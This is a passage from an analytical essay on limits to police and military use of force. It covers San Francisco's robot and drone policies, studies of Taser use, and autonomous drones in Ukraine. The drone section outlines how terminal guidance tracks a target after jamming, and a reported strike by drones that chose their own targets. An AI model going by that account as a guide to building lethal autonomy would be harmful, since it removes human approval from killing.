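On 6 December Peskin also had the board copy the file, narrow the copy to ground robots and send it to the Rules Committee, so that supervisors could consider a limited permission later. The committee does not appear to have sent such a permission to the full board since. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in May 2026, still contains the sentence that rules out deadly force by robots.

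The board also renewed its approval of the department's equipment on 29 July 2025 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025) and again, by 11–0, on 30 June 2026 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Resolution No. 390-26*, 2026). Only five of the members who voted in June 2026 had been on the board in 2022, so the ban has stayed in place even though most of the people who adopted it have left the board. It has not faced a direct challenge, however, because these votes covered the department's whole annual report.

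The yearly review looks less demanding in practice than on paper. In May 2024, Preston complained to the police chief that the department had not filed the annual report the law requires (*Letter of Inquiry Regarding SFPD Compliance With Assembly Bill 481*, 2024). The department had produced one by July, since it answered his questions about the report in *Inquiry regarding Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2023 Annual Report* (San Francisco Police Department, 2024). The department says that two community meetings on the latest report, in February 2026, drew no public feedback. That report, *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (San Francisco Police Department, 2026), says that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024", which looks like a line left over from the year before.

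Still, the reports show that in 2025 officers used ThrowBots, small camera robots that can be tossed into a building, seven times during high-risk operations and search warrants. They used the other robots only in training, and nobody was hurt. An earlier report prompted 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024), which treated the warrant searches as alarming. But the policy the supervisors approved in 2022 already listed "executing a warrant" among the permitted uses. If that is too broad, the problem is in the original policy, not in how the police interpreted it.

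The ban covers only deadly force, a gap that could matter more. In its November 2022 statement, the department classed a breaching charge carried by a robot as an intermediate force option, which would move up a category if it killed or seriously injured someone. The posted policy still authorizes explosive breaching tools and robot-mounted disruptors for encounters with barricaded suspects and active shooters. Their stated purpose is to open doors and disable devices. A robot could therefore take a charge to the door of an occupied room, and whether the ban applied would depend partly on what the police said the charge was for.

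### San Francisco's drones

Flying drones come under a separate policy, which the board approved in 2024, and their use has grown quickly. The department's annual report gives about 1,122 deployments for January to August 2025. City data in San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026) show 1,391 flights in January and February 2026, 673 percent more than in the same months of 2025, which implies about 180 flights in the earlier period. Other departments have also started using drones, including Public Works, which has used them to investigate illegal dumping. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that police drone use has outpaced the department's written policy and escaped existing local and state oversight.

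San Francisco's police commission approved a new police drone policy 5–1 on 14 October 2026 (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*). The policy then needed the Board of Supervisors' approval. It would forbid "general surveillance" and require a warrant before officers use a drone specifically to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. It would also allow flights for "public safety", a phrase that could cover most of what police do.

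These drones gather images and are not weapons, so the figures don't directly measure the use of force. But they show how quickly a police tool can become routine when it is cheap, easy to launch and loosely regulated. Police deployed the ground robots seven times in a year under a policy from the same board.

### State laws and the police exception

In 2015, a year before Dallas, Representative Rick Becker proposed a bill in North Dakota's legislature to forbid all weapons on police drones. According to Slate, a lobbyist for the state's peace officers' association had it amended to forbid only lethal ones, leaving police free to fly drones with Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets. Becker said he would have preferred a "nice, red line" against any weapon. The amendment left the operator in control and changed only which weapons the operator could be authorized to fire. Oakland's police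 reached roughly the same position seven years later.

Some legislatures have adopted or considered broader bans. Vermont's criminal code forbids anyone to equip a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon or to fire a projectile from one. In March 2021, two New York City council members introduced a bill to stop the city's police from using armed robots or threatening people with them. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other places.

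Many later bills have mainly targeted civilians. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a state bill that exempts the police and the military, and contrasts it with a Montana bill that would also bind local police. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, called the New York bill an "important step" but wanted more done about the police.

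The Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155–1 in 2026 for a bill that looks much tougher. The *Daily Hampshire Gazette* reports that it would ban anyone in the state from making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot, with mandatory prison terms starting at 18 months. But police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or against "imminent threats". *Popular Science* described an earlier Massachusetts bill as making an exception for police bomb squads. If both summaries are accurate, the exception has grown from bomb squads' normal work into something close to the permission San Francisco abandoned. The *Gazette*'s account does not mention any limit on which officers could approve such a use.

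### Drones in schools

Companies have also proposed armed drones for schools. In June 2026, EFF reported that Campus Guardian Angel would run pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. Its drones are designed to swarm a gunman, distract or crash into him, and shoot irritants at him. A few years earlier, the police supplier Axon had paused a plan to use Taser-armed drones against school shooters after a public backlash.

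EFF doubts that using drones to stop a gunman will work. The demonstrations it found online show drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, whereas a real gunman might shoot at a small moving drone and hit people running away behind it. It is also unclear who would decide to send the drones at someone. A rule that binds only a police department may not apply to a company working for a school, even when the company does work normally expected of the police.

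EFF wants laws that cover both drones and ground robots and forbid using either to harm anyone, including with less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray and Tasers. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines. Such laws would close the gaps left in San Francisco and North Dakota. Ending those purchases would make armed robots rarer but would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because the police there bought an ordinary bomb-disposal robot and armed it themselves.

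The group sometimes overstates how little law there is. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) describes people realizing that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That may be true of most of the country, but it is not true of Vermont or San Francisco.

### A last resort, or a first step?

The police argument for keeping the option rests mostly on Dallas, where the gunman had already killed five officers and had not surrendered after two hours of talks. Sending more officers towards him would have risked their lives. San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his department needed a "last resort option" for such a tragedy. This argument is reasonable, because if officers would be justified in shooting someone, it is not obvious why they should have to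 stand within range to do it.

The argument also rests on one case, and nobody can know whether the Dallas gunman would have given up later. Preston told the board that there had been "zero showing of necessity". He had a point about the procedure, since AB 481 lets the board approve equipment only if there is no reasonable alternative. A police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan for delivering lethal force by robot, because such events would be so rare. Without such a plan, it is difficult for supervisors to judge whether the option is necessary or how officers should train for it.

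Opponents also worry that distance impairs officers' judgement. Mission Local cites ACLU advice that officers see less through a robot than in person, which makes them more likely to misuse force or hit the wrong target. But an operator who is out of danger has less need to act quickly, so distance might make some officers more patient. One lethal use is far too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

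Function creep was the objection that persuaded most campaigners. EFF pointed out in 2022 that San Francisco's draft policy let police take robots to arrests, warrant searches and loosely defined "critical incidents". Police could therefore bring an armed robot to almost any arrest, even if they could kill with it only when danger was imminent. EFF argued that courts had often failed to enforce that standard. It also gave examples of equipment whose use had already spread in this way, including military-grade Predator drones flown over protests. The growth of San Francisco's drone flights since then fits the same pattern.

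However, Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police departments often turn down what companies offer them. For example, departments had not wanted the specialized claymore mines that firms had developed for ending sieges. The six years after Dallas also count against the idea that one lethal use quickly makes the next one ordinary.

San Francisco's experience can't settle this disagreement, because the city's permission for lethal robots lasted a week and never took effect. Nobody found out whether three senior officers would have reserved the robots for sieges, or whether a later board would have let sergeants approve them. Records of Taser use are better evidence of the durability of limits on who may use a weapon and when.

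## What do Taser records show about limits on who may use a weapon and when?

Police rules on Tasers usually limit which officers may carry one and what a person must be doing before an officer may fire it. In 2010 Chicago allowed more officers to carry Tasers, apparently without changing the rules on when they could fire them. In 2016 a federal appeals court tightened the rules on when officers in five states could fire Tasers, but didn't change who could carry them. Because police departments record their use of force, researchers could count what happened after each change.

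### The weapon and its spread

A Taser fires two darts on thin wires. A current passes between the darts and makes the target's muscles contract, so the person briefly loses control of their body. An officer can also press the handset against someone, a method called drive-stun, which hurts but doesn't disable them. Most people who are shocked have minor injuries or none, but more than 200 had died after a shock by 2011, according to government figures in Ba and Grogger's *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018).

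The manufacturer, Axon (formerly Taser International), promoted the Taser as able to do a gun's job, claiming it had more "stopping power" than a .357 Magnum. In 2015 its chief executive put the success rate in the field at 80 to 95 percent. APM Reports checked the databases of several large police departments and found lower rates in all of them, according to WCBE's *Despite Widespread Use, Police Rate Tasers As Less Effective Than Believed*. One reason is that the darts must land at least 12 inches apart to disable someone reliably, and most models achieved that only from 7 feet or more. Police in New York and Fort Worth fired from closer than the reliable range about three quarters of the time.

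Axon estimated that about 400,000 American patrol officers carried Tasers in 2019. A University of Cambridge article from about the same time gives a figure of half a million police officers, which may include some who do not patrol. Newer national totals are hard to find. England and Wales, where most police carry no gun, widened access to Tasers in steps. StopWatch's *The Use of Tasers in London* (2016) describes a 2003 trial limited to specialist firearms officers, an extension to other officers in 2008, and a 2012 programme to supply every London borough.

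### Chicago gives Tasers to patrol officers

Chicago police bought their first Tasers in 2004 and issued them only to sergeants and field training officers. A patrol officer who wanted one at the scene presumably had to call a sergeant. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car.

The department let more officers use Tasers from a known date, but it does not seem to have changed the rule on when to use them. That rule allowed a Taser against anyone who actively resisted, including people who only ran away, but not against people who passively refused to cooperate. The change is therefore a natural experiment on loosening an authorization rule. Because the department also handed out the weapons, the experiment cannot separate the effect of permission from the effect of having a Taser within reach.

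Ba and Grogger analysed the department's reports on 36,112 incidents between 2005 and 2015 using a method called difference in differences. Patrol officers' use of force might have changed after 2010 even without the new policy, for instance because crime changed. To estimate that change, Ba and Grogger used the change among sergeants, who worked in the same city and had Tasers throughout. They then subtracted it from the change among patrol officers to estimate the policy's effect.

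The table gives monthly rates per 100 officers. "Sergeants" includes field training officers, and their figures cover only incidents they handled without patrol officers. This excludes calls where a sergeant came just to bring a Taser.

| | Jan 2005 – Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 – Aug 2012 | Sep 2012 – Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taser incidents, patrol officers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Taser incidents, sergeants | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
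| All reported force, patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| All reported force, sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Firearm incidents, patrol officers | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Firearm incidents, sergeants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Injuries to officers, patrol officers | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Injuries to officers, sergeants | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Patrol officers' Taser incidents rose by 0.53 and sergeants' by 0.02, so the policy added about 0.51 incidents a month per 100 patrol officers. Patrol officers acting without a sergeant had almost never used Tasers, but then used them more than twenty times as often under the same written conditions. Limiting who had a Taser had evidently done more to keep its use rare than limiting when it could be used. The lasting increase across the department was smaller, roughly a doubling, partly because sergeants had already been using Tasers.

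Then, in late 2012, Taser use fell by about half in both groups, after the department bought a new model and required every officer to recertify on it. Since the 2010 rollout, the manufacturer had expanded its training course to cover health risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger conclude that training seems to matter. That is plausible, but everyone retrained at the same time, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and the new model might also have contributed to the drop. Even after the drop, patrol officers used Tasers at least ten times as often as before 2010.

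The effect on overall use of force is less clear. Relative to sergeants, patrol officers used force about 10 percent more often in the first period, though the evidence for this is weak, and an estimated 14 percent less often in the second. But the table shows that patrol officers used force about as often in the second period as before 2010 (2.63 against 2.59), while sergeants used it more. The 14 percent is a real reduction only if patrol officers would otherwise have increased their use of force as sergeants did. The two groups followed parallel trends before 2010, which supports that assumption, but I would not put much weight on a reduction that comes almost entirely from a change in the comparison group.

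The fall in officer injuries is more convincing because most of it appears in the patrol officers' own figures. The share of their force incidents that injured an officer dropped from 32 to 25 percent in the first period and stayed there. Civilian injuries did not detectably change.

Chicago's records show no clear fall in firearm use, but the estimates are uncertain even with 733 firearm incidents, far more than earlier studies had. For the second period, the estimate is a fall of 0.016 incidents a month per 100 patrol officers, with a standard error of 0.014 and a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.043 to a rise of about 0.011. The starting rate was about 0.05, so the range runs from a fall of more than three quarters to a rise of about a fifth. A large fall is less plausible in the first period, where the estimate is a small rise. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers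 and Police Use of Firearms*, also analysed the change as an event study, which tracks outcomes before and after a dated event, and again found a large increase in Taser use and no decrease in firearm use.

The APM Reports investigation suggests that police kept using guns because Tasers sometimes failed. Between 2015 and 2017, American police shot and killed more than 250 people after a Taser had failed to subdue them, about one in twelve fatal police shootings. In over 100 of these cases, the person became more aggressive after police fired the Taser. The count excludes encounters in which a Taser worked and nobody needed to shoot, so it doesn't show whether Tasers prevent more shootings than they provoke.

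### Safer incidents, or more of them?

Comparisons between police departments have been more favorable to Tasers. In *Comparing safety outcomes in police use-of-force cases for law enforcement agencies*, a study for the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, Taylor, Woods and colleagues (2009) matched seven agencies that had adopted Tasers or similar weapons with six that had not. They collected about four years of records from each agency, divided between the periods before and after adoption. In the later period, officers were injured in 8 percent of force incidents at agencies with Tasers and 20 percent at the others. Suspects were injured in 26 percent and 43 percent, respectively. Agencies with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures. The study found no difference in suspect deaths, but there were only 44, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

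These are injury rates per incident, which can fall even as the number of injuries rises. Suppose a department has 100 force incidents a year and 30 of them injure a suspect. Its officers then get Tasers and use them in 50 more encounters that they would have settled by talking, injuring 5 more people. The injury rate falls from 30 to 23 percent, but 35 people are hurt instead of 30. Ba and Grogger raise this problem and mention that the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after. Other causes could explain that increase.

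The clearest evidence that officers will use Tasers in place of guns comes from a training exercise that Sousa and colleagues ran in 2010, which Ba and Grogger also describe. Half of the 64 officers had a Taser as well as their usual weapons. When role-players offered potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers turned to their firearms, compared with 7 of the 32 who had them. Officers in an exercise know nobody will die, so real encounters may well go differently, but the experiment shows that some officers will choose the Taser when they have one.

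*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial in the City of London Police between June 2016 and June 2017. It compared 400 frontline shifts that included an officer carrying a Taser with 400 that did not. The Taser carriers used force 48 percent more often than officers on the shifts without Tasers, and colleagues who worked alongside the carriers without a Taser used force 19 percent more often. Officers drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice, so almost all the extra force took other forms, such as handcuffing and restraint.

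Ariel and colleagues attribute this to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people aggressive and officers respond in kind. They also report twice as many assaults on officers during Taser shifts, but the counts were only six and three. If Tasers made no difference, six or more of the nine assaults would still fall on Taser shifts about a quarter of the time. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the City force is small and unusual (PoliticsHome, *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser*). That is a fair reason not to apply the 48 percent figure to other cities, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of shifts, since both took place in the same force.

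If the London result is right, limiting who carries a weapon affects more than the use of that weapon. Podratsky's student thesis in economics at the University of Virginia found that giving Tasers to all patrol officers cancelled the improvement in officer safety that came with having any Taser programme, which would be consistent with the London result. Officer injuries fell in Chicago, which points the other way, and I don't think the available studies show which result is typical.

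### A court narrows the rule

Ronald Armstrong, who had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, left a hospital in Pinehurst, North Carolina, in April 2011. A doctor judged him a danger to himself and ordered him back. Welty points out in *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers* that the doctor made no finding that Armstrong endangered anyone else. When police approached, Armstrong wrapped himself around a signpost and refused to move. An officer pressed a Taser against him and shocked him five times. Officers then pulled him off the post and held him face down, and he stopped breathing and died.

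His estate sued. In *Estate of Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (2016), the Fourth Circuit appeals court decided that the officers had used unconstitutionally excessive force, but granted them immunity from damages because the law on Tasers had been unclear at the time. Judge Stephanie Thacker wrote that officers "should now be on notice", according to Claims Journal's *Five States Affected by Federal Appeals Court Restriction on Police Use* (2016). After the ruling, an officer in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia or the Carolinas who used a Taser on someone who resisted but posed no immediate danger risked having to pay damages personally.

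DLG Learning Center's *Use of the Electronic Control Weapon* explains that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had already called the Taser an "intermediate, significant level of force" that needs a strong government interest to justify it. *Armstrong* is a more useful test because people measured what happened afterward.

Taser use fell sharply in several cities after the 4th Circuit's ruling. *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use* (Insurance Journal, 2017), a Reuters investigation, found that use fell between 2015 and 2016 by 47 percent in Baltimore, 55 percent in Charleston, 60 percent in Greensboro, 65 percent in Virginia Beach and 95 percent in Norfolk. At least eight major cities in the five states had adopted stricter policies. Reuters gave no figures for cities outside those states, so some of the decline might have happened without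 the ruling. *Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers* (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski, 2022) tested the timing more carefully with an interrupted time series, a method that checks for a change in trend at a particular date. It found that officers in one large agency used Tasers, and threatened people with them, significantly less after the ruling.

Departments read the same ruling differently. The Municipal Association of South Carolina quotes the police chief of Bennettsville, who thought that using a Taser now required a "life-or-death situation". That is stricter than the court's test of immediate danger. Summerville's police had already limited Tasers to cases of active resistance and made only minor changes.

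In 2018 researchers sent a questionnaire to 169 agencies with at least 75 officers in the five states. Kaminski and Boehme (2022), in *South Carolina 2017 Law Enforcement Census*, analysed 61 replies. Eighty percent of the agencies had changed their training because of *Armstrong*, and nearly half had moved the Taser on their scale of force options, almost always to a higher level. But about half still equipped every regular patrol officer with a Taser, and 90 percent equipped at least half of them. The court had narrowed when officers could use the weapon, and departments mostly kept it on their belts. One North Carolina sheriff's office even turned down deputies who asked to stop carrying theirs. (The survey would have missed departments that gave up Tasers altogether, because it told them to skip the questions.)

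There is some evidence that tighter limits on Tasers lead officers to use worse kinds of force. Forty-six percent of the agencies that answered the question reported more use of unarmed physical force after the ruling, and about a quarter reported more injuries to officers. In the agency that Boehme and colleagues studied, officers threatened people with guns more often, although injuries to suspects fell. The survey report also cites a study of Dallas, where officer injuries rose modestly after the department moved Tasers up its scale of force.

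The most serious finding is that police shootings increased significantly in the Fourth Circuit after the Armstrong decision, while weekly shootings fell in comparable states outside it (Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure, 2022, *A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision*). This is hard to reconcile with Chicago, where handing out Tasers led to no detectable fall in firearm use, though the Chicago estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

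It is also unclear how the ruling would have caused the increase. *Armstrong* barred Tasers only in encounters without immediate danger, where officers could not lawfully shoot either, so officers who followed the law could not have directly replaced Tasers with guns. Perhaps some encounters that a Taser would have ended early continued until someone's life was at risk, or officers misread the ruling and did not use Tasers even when it allowed them. The comparison with other states helps avoid mistaking a national trend for an effect of the ruling, but something else may have happened in those five states in 2016. I would treat the increase as a real possibility that needs another study.

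*Armstrong* has been hard to undo. Taser International, police departments and law enforcement organizations urged Pinehurst's lawyer to appeal the new rule, even though Pinehurst had won the case. The company and two police organizations filed briefs in support, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2016. Police chiefs and city councils in the five states can't repeal the limit.

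### San Francisco never buys them

In March 2010, the month Chicago gave Tasers to patrol officers, San Francisco's police commission voted 4–3 against them, according to Police Magazine's *SF Police Commission Nixes TASER Use* (2010). The commission sets the department's policy. It also rejected Tasers in 2004 and again later in 2010, according to San Francisco Bay View's *San Franciscans push back on Tasers*.

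In 2016 the US Justice Department then urged the city to "strongly consider" Tasers, partly to reduce police shootings (San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Presentation on Conducted Energy Devices* (2017)). The commission authorized them in November 2017, again by 4–3, and approved detailed rules in March 2018. The rules limited the use of Tasers on people who were pregnant, elderly, frail or apparently children, or when officers had credible information that the person was seriously ill (Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Commission Approves Restrictive Taser Policy* (2018)).

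The police union tried to loosen those rules before any patrol officer had a Taser. It put Proposition H on the June 2018 ballot, and opponents said the measure would let officers use Tasers in non-violent situations. More than 60 percent of voters rejected it, according to preliminary results in CBS News' *San Francisco Voters Reject SFPOA Measure On Stun Guns*. Police Magazine's *California Department Sees Setback in Effort to Get TASERs* (2018) reported that a committee of the Board of Supervisors cut the money for Tasers later that month. The department had asked for $3 million. The committee removed another $1 million the next year, and Supervisor Sandra Lee Fewer told Mission Local that deaths involving Tasers in neighbouring San Mateo County had influenced the members.

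A city task force ruled that the 2017 meeting had broken open-meetings law, but the commission split 3–3 when it discussed its response in February 2019, which left the Taser policy in place (48 Hills (2019)). Police officers therefore had permission to use Tasers, but nobody would buy the weapons for them. They still did not use Tasers in September 2025, according to Mission Local's *Armed with scissors, SFPD countered with guns* (2025). It is unclear whether the 2017 authorization remains formally in force. Deputies under the city's sheriff, a separate official, do carry Tasers, and KTVU's *San Francisco sheriff uses Taser to subdue armed man* describes the sheriff firing one personally.

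San Francisco's experience shows little about whether Tasers save lives. In 2019 Mission Local noted that the city's police, who had no Tasers, had gone more than a year without shooting anyone. In September 2025 they shot a man who had scissors, and an anonymous police expert told the same outlet that a less-lethal weapon would have been a far better first choice. Officers were already required to carry pepper spray and a gun that fires less-lethal rounds.

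The city's experience shows more about how a limit lasts. A single vote was enough to undo the commission's refusal. Tasers stayed off patrol because the supervisors, a second body, controlled the money. A required second vote similarly stopped the same city's permission for lethal robots. The supervisors also had the easier task, since they only had to refuse each request for funds and did not need to repeal anything.

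### From Tasers to armed machines

Taser records are evidence about function creep, not machine autonomy, because a person fires every Taser. They are most relevant when an army keeps a human in the loop but lowers the rank required to approve a strike. Chicago did something close to this when it moved Tasers from sergeants to patrol officers, and Taser use multiplied even though the written conditions for use stayed the same. An army that lets sergeants approve strikes that once needed a colonel should therefore probably expect more strikes, even if its rules on lawful targets stay the same. The size of the increase is unknown, because soldiers in combat encounter targets at a different rate from police on patrol.

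Some of the limits on Taser use would work poorly on a machine that selects its own targets. After Chicago retrained its officers, their Taser use fell by half, perhaps because they had learned about their legal liability. Liability can't deter software, so engineers would have to change the code, or commanders would have to stop letting the machine select targets. *Armstrong* began when a family sued the officers in an American court, which the families of people killed by American forces abroad mostly can't do.

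San Francisco's budget lock works only when a purchase is required. A legislature could use the same method to stop an army from acquiring an armed robot. But it would do little to stop an army from switching on the autonomous mode of a turret like the Bullfrog that it has already bought, because that requires no new purchase.

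## Does the requirement survive when links fail and attacks come fast?

An approval requirement's survival in wartime depends heavily on whether soldiers still find it workable. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, thinks they no longer do. His essay *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point in August 2026, calls the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine".

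Carey argues that approving each shot requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link, fast targets leave less time to decide, and large numbers of drones use up the operator's attention. These pressures weaken the authorization requirement to different degrees.

### When the link drops

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, and both armies jam these signals. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 km of the front on either side. Jamming in this zone routinely cuts pilots off from their drones.

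Ukrainian developers responded with terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how it works. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video.
2. While the picture is still good, the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker, and the software locks onto it.
3. Jamming cuts the link.
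4. The software keeps finding the object in each new video frame and steers towards it.
5. The drone hits or misses, and the pilot may not see which.

Simple versions follow a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a line of trees can make them lose the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a vision module for roughly $70 that recognises the object itself and can keep following it in both cases.

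*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of the Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent similar figures from one brigade, though these were preliminary and he was selling the product. Few commanders would give up even half that gain.

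The time a drone flies after the last human input depends on its speed and its distance from the target when the pilot locks on. Carey puts that distance at hundreds of metres. According to CSIS, the range at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and 2 km in the best conditions. *Україна тестує в бою реактивний дрон-перехоплювач зі швидкістю до понад 600 км/год* (Журавльов, 2026) reports that Ukraine is testing a jet-powered interceptor that exceeds 600 km/h, or about 167 metres per second. Ordinary attack drones are much slower, so the table also uses an assumed speed of 100 km/h. The table assumes a stationary target.

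| Distance at lock-on | Flight time at 600 km/h | Flight time at 100 km/h (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 500 m | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 1 km | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 2 km | 12 seconds | 72 seconds |

At the slower speed, a drone locked onto its target from 500 metres flies for about 18 seconds, during which no one can call it off. Someone walking at a normal pace covers 25 metres in that time, enough to leave a house and reach the truck the pilot selected. A soldier could also drop his weapon and surrender.

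The pilot can no longer call off the attack, but they did approve this particular one. A human is therefore still in the loop, as with an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. This becomes less clear as the software improves. A module that recognises trucks, rather than just following pixels, might lose the selected truck behind some trees, pick up a different one, and attack a target that nobody had approved. It is unclear how often this happens.

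### When attacks come fast

Operators have the least time to act in air defence. Russia sends Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and newer ones have jet engines or manoeuvre to avoid interceptors. Software can correct an interceptor's course faster than a pilot can over a delayed radio link.

In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region (Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*). He said the operator does the remaining 5 percent by choosing a target on a screen and clicking once (InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини*, 2026). The interceptor then launches, flies to the Shahed, recognises it and steers into it.

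That click is a real approval, since a person has chosen one particular Shahed. The designers automated the chase because people are too slow for it. Requiring a click slows the defenders little when one drone is approaching and they have several minutes' warning, but it slows them more when dozens arrive together.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes another Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, as designed to work without a person approving each interception. It argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval can kill more people than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. This is probably the best case for dropping per-shot approval, because the target has nobody aboard and is on its way to kill people. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar allowance for some defensive weapons.

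Ukraine's own rules may not allow that. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of interception. If so, either the Octopus has an exemption or the Cipher Brief is describing what the Octopus can do rather than how crews are permitted to use it.

### When there are too many drones to watch

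Fedorov said in September that drones now carry out about 95 percent of Ukraine's battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A pilot normally flies one FPV drone at a time, and Ukraine is short of pilots. Russia outnumbers it by about three to one, and a Russian unit called Rubicon specialises in killing drone operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its operators in a week.

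Developers therefore want each pilot to control many drones. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply the FPV force "by a factor of 100". If one person had to approve every attack by 100 drones, and each drone found one target in half an hour, that person would receive a request every 18 seconds on average.

Ukrainian analysts already face many proposed targets. The Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage, can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. Many people share the work of reviewing them, and Avengers can't fire weapons.

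The number of targets seems to be the most serious of these threats to the approval requirement. Pilots still choose the target when they lock it before the link fails or use a one-click interceptor. But the obvious way to approve more targets carefully is to employ more people, which Ukraine can't easily do.

### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. He made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

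In Kokhanovskyy's account, a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* explains that the drones were launched and then switched into a mode, nicknamed "Terminator", in which they hunted for targets inside a defined area. They had no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones sent over afterwards showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

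This would be an autonomous weapon by any of the usual definitions, since the drones chose what to attack. Kokhanovskyy's description mentions no limit on the type of target, so a medic or a civilian might have counted as something the drone "sees".

The evidence for the test is thin, and UNITED24 Media says it consists only of Kokhanovskyy's statements. Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge, notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Because the drones sent no video, nobody watched them choose or strike their targets. The later flight could show damage, but in such a heavily shelled area it would have been hard to tell which weapon caused it. Kokhanovskyy's statements cover perhaps three targets, and it is unclear what the other drones did.

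He also has a commercial motive. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, which for now needs a human only at the last step. But a drone maker gains little by admitting to a test that may have broken his government's rules, and the technology he describes is plausible. A test like this probably took place, but the deaths are less certain.

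His company has not repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic took this as a sign that the army had found drones more effective with people in control. That is possible, but the company may have held back because the ministry objected.

### What Ukraine's rules say

It is hard to tell whether the 2024 test broke a rule. CSIS reported in early 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, though in practice people still made the decisions to attack. An expert interviewed that March in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military uses of AI. If both were right, human approval in 2024 was a custom that a team could depart from without breaking any written rule.

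By mid-2026 there was a rule, but accounts of it differ. UNITED24 Media says the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. Mako describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage of interception. That can't be right if "final stage" means the last seconds of flight, because the ministry promotes terminal guidance, which uses AI in those seconds.

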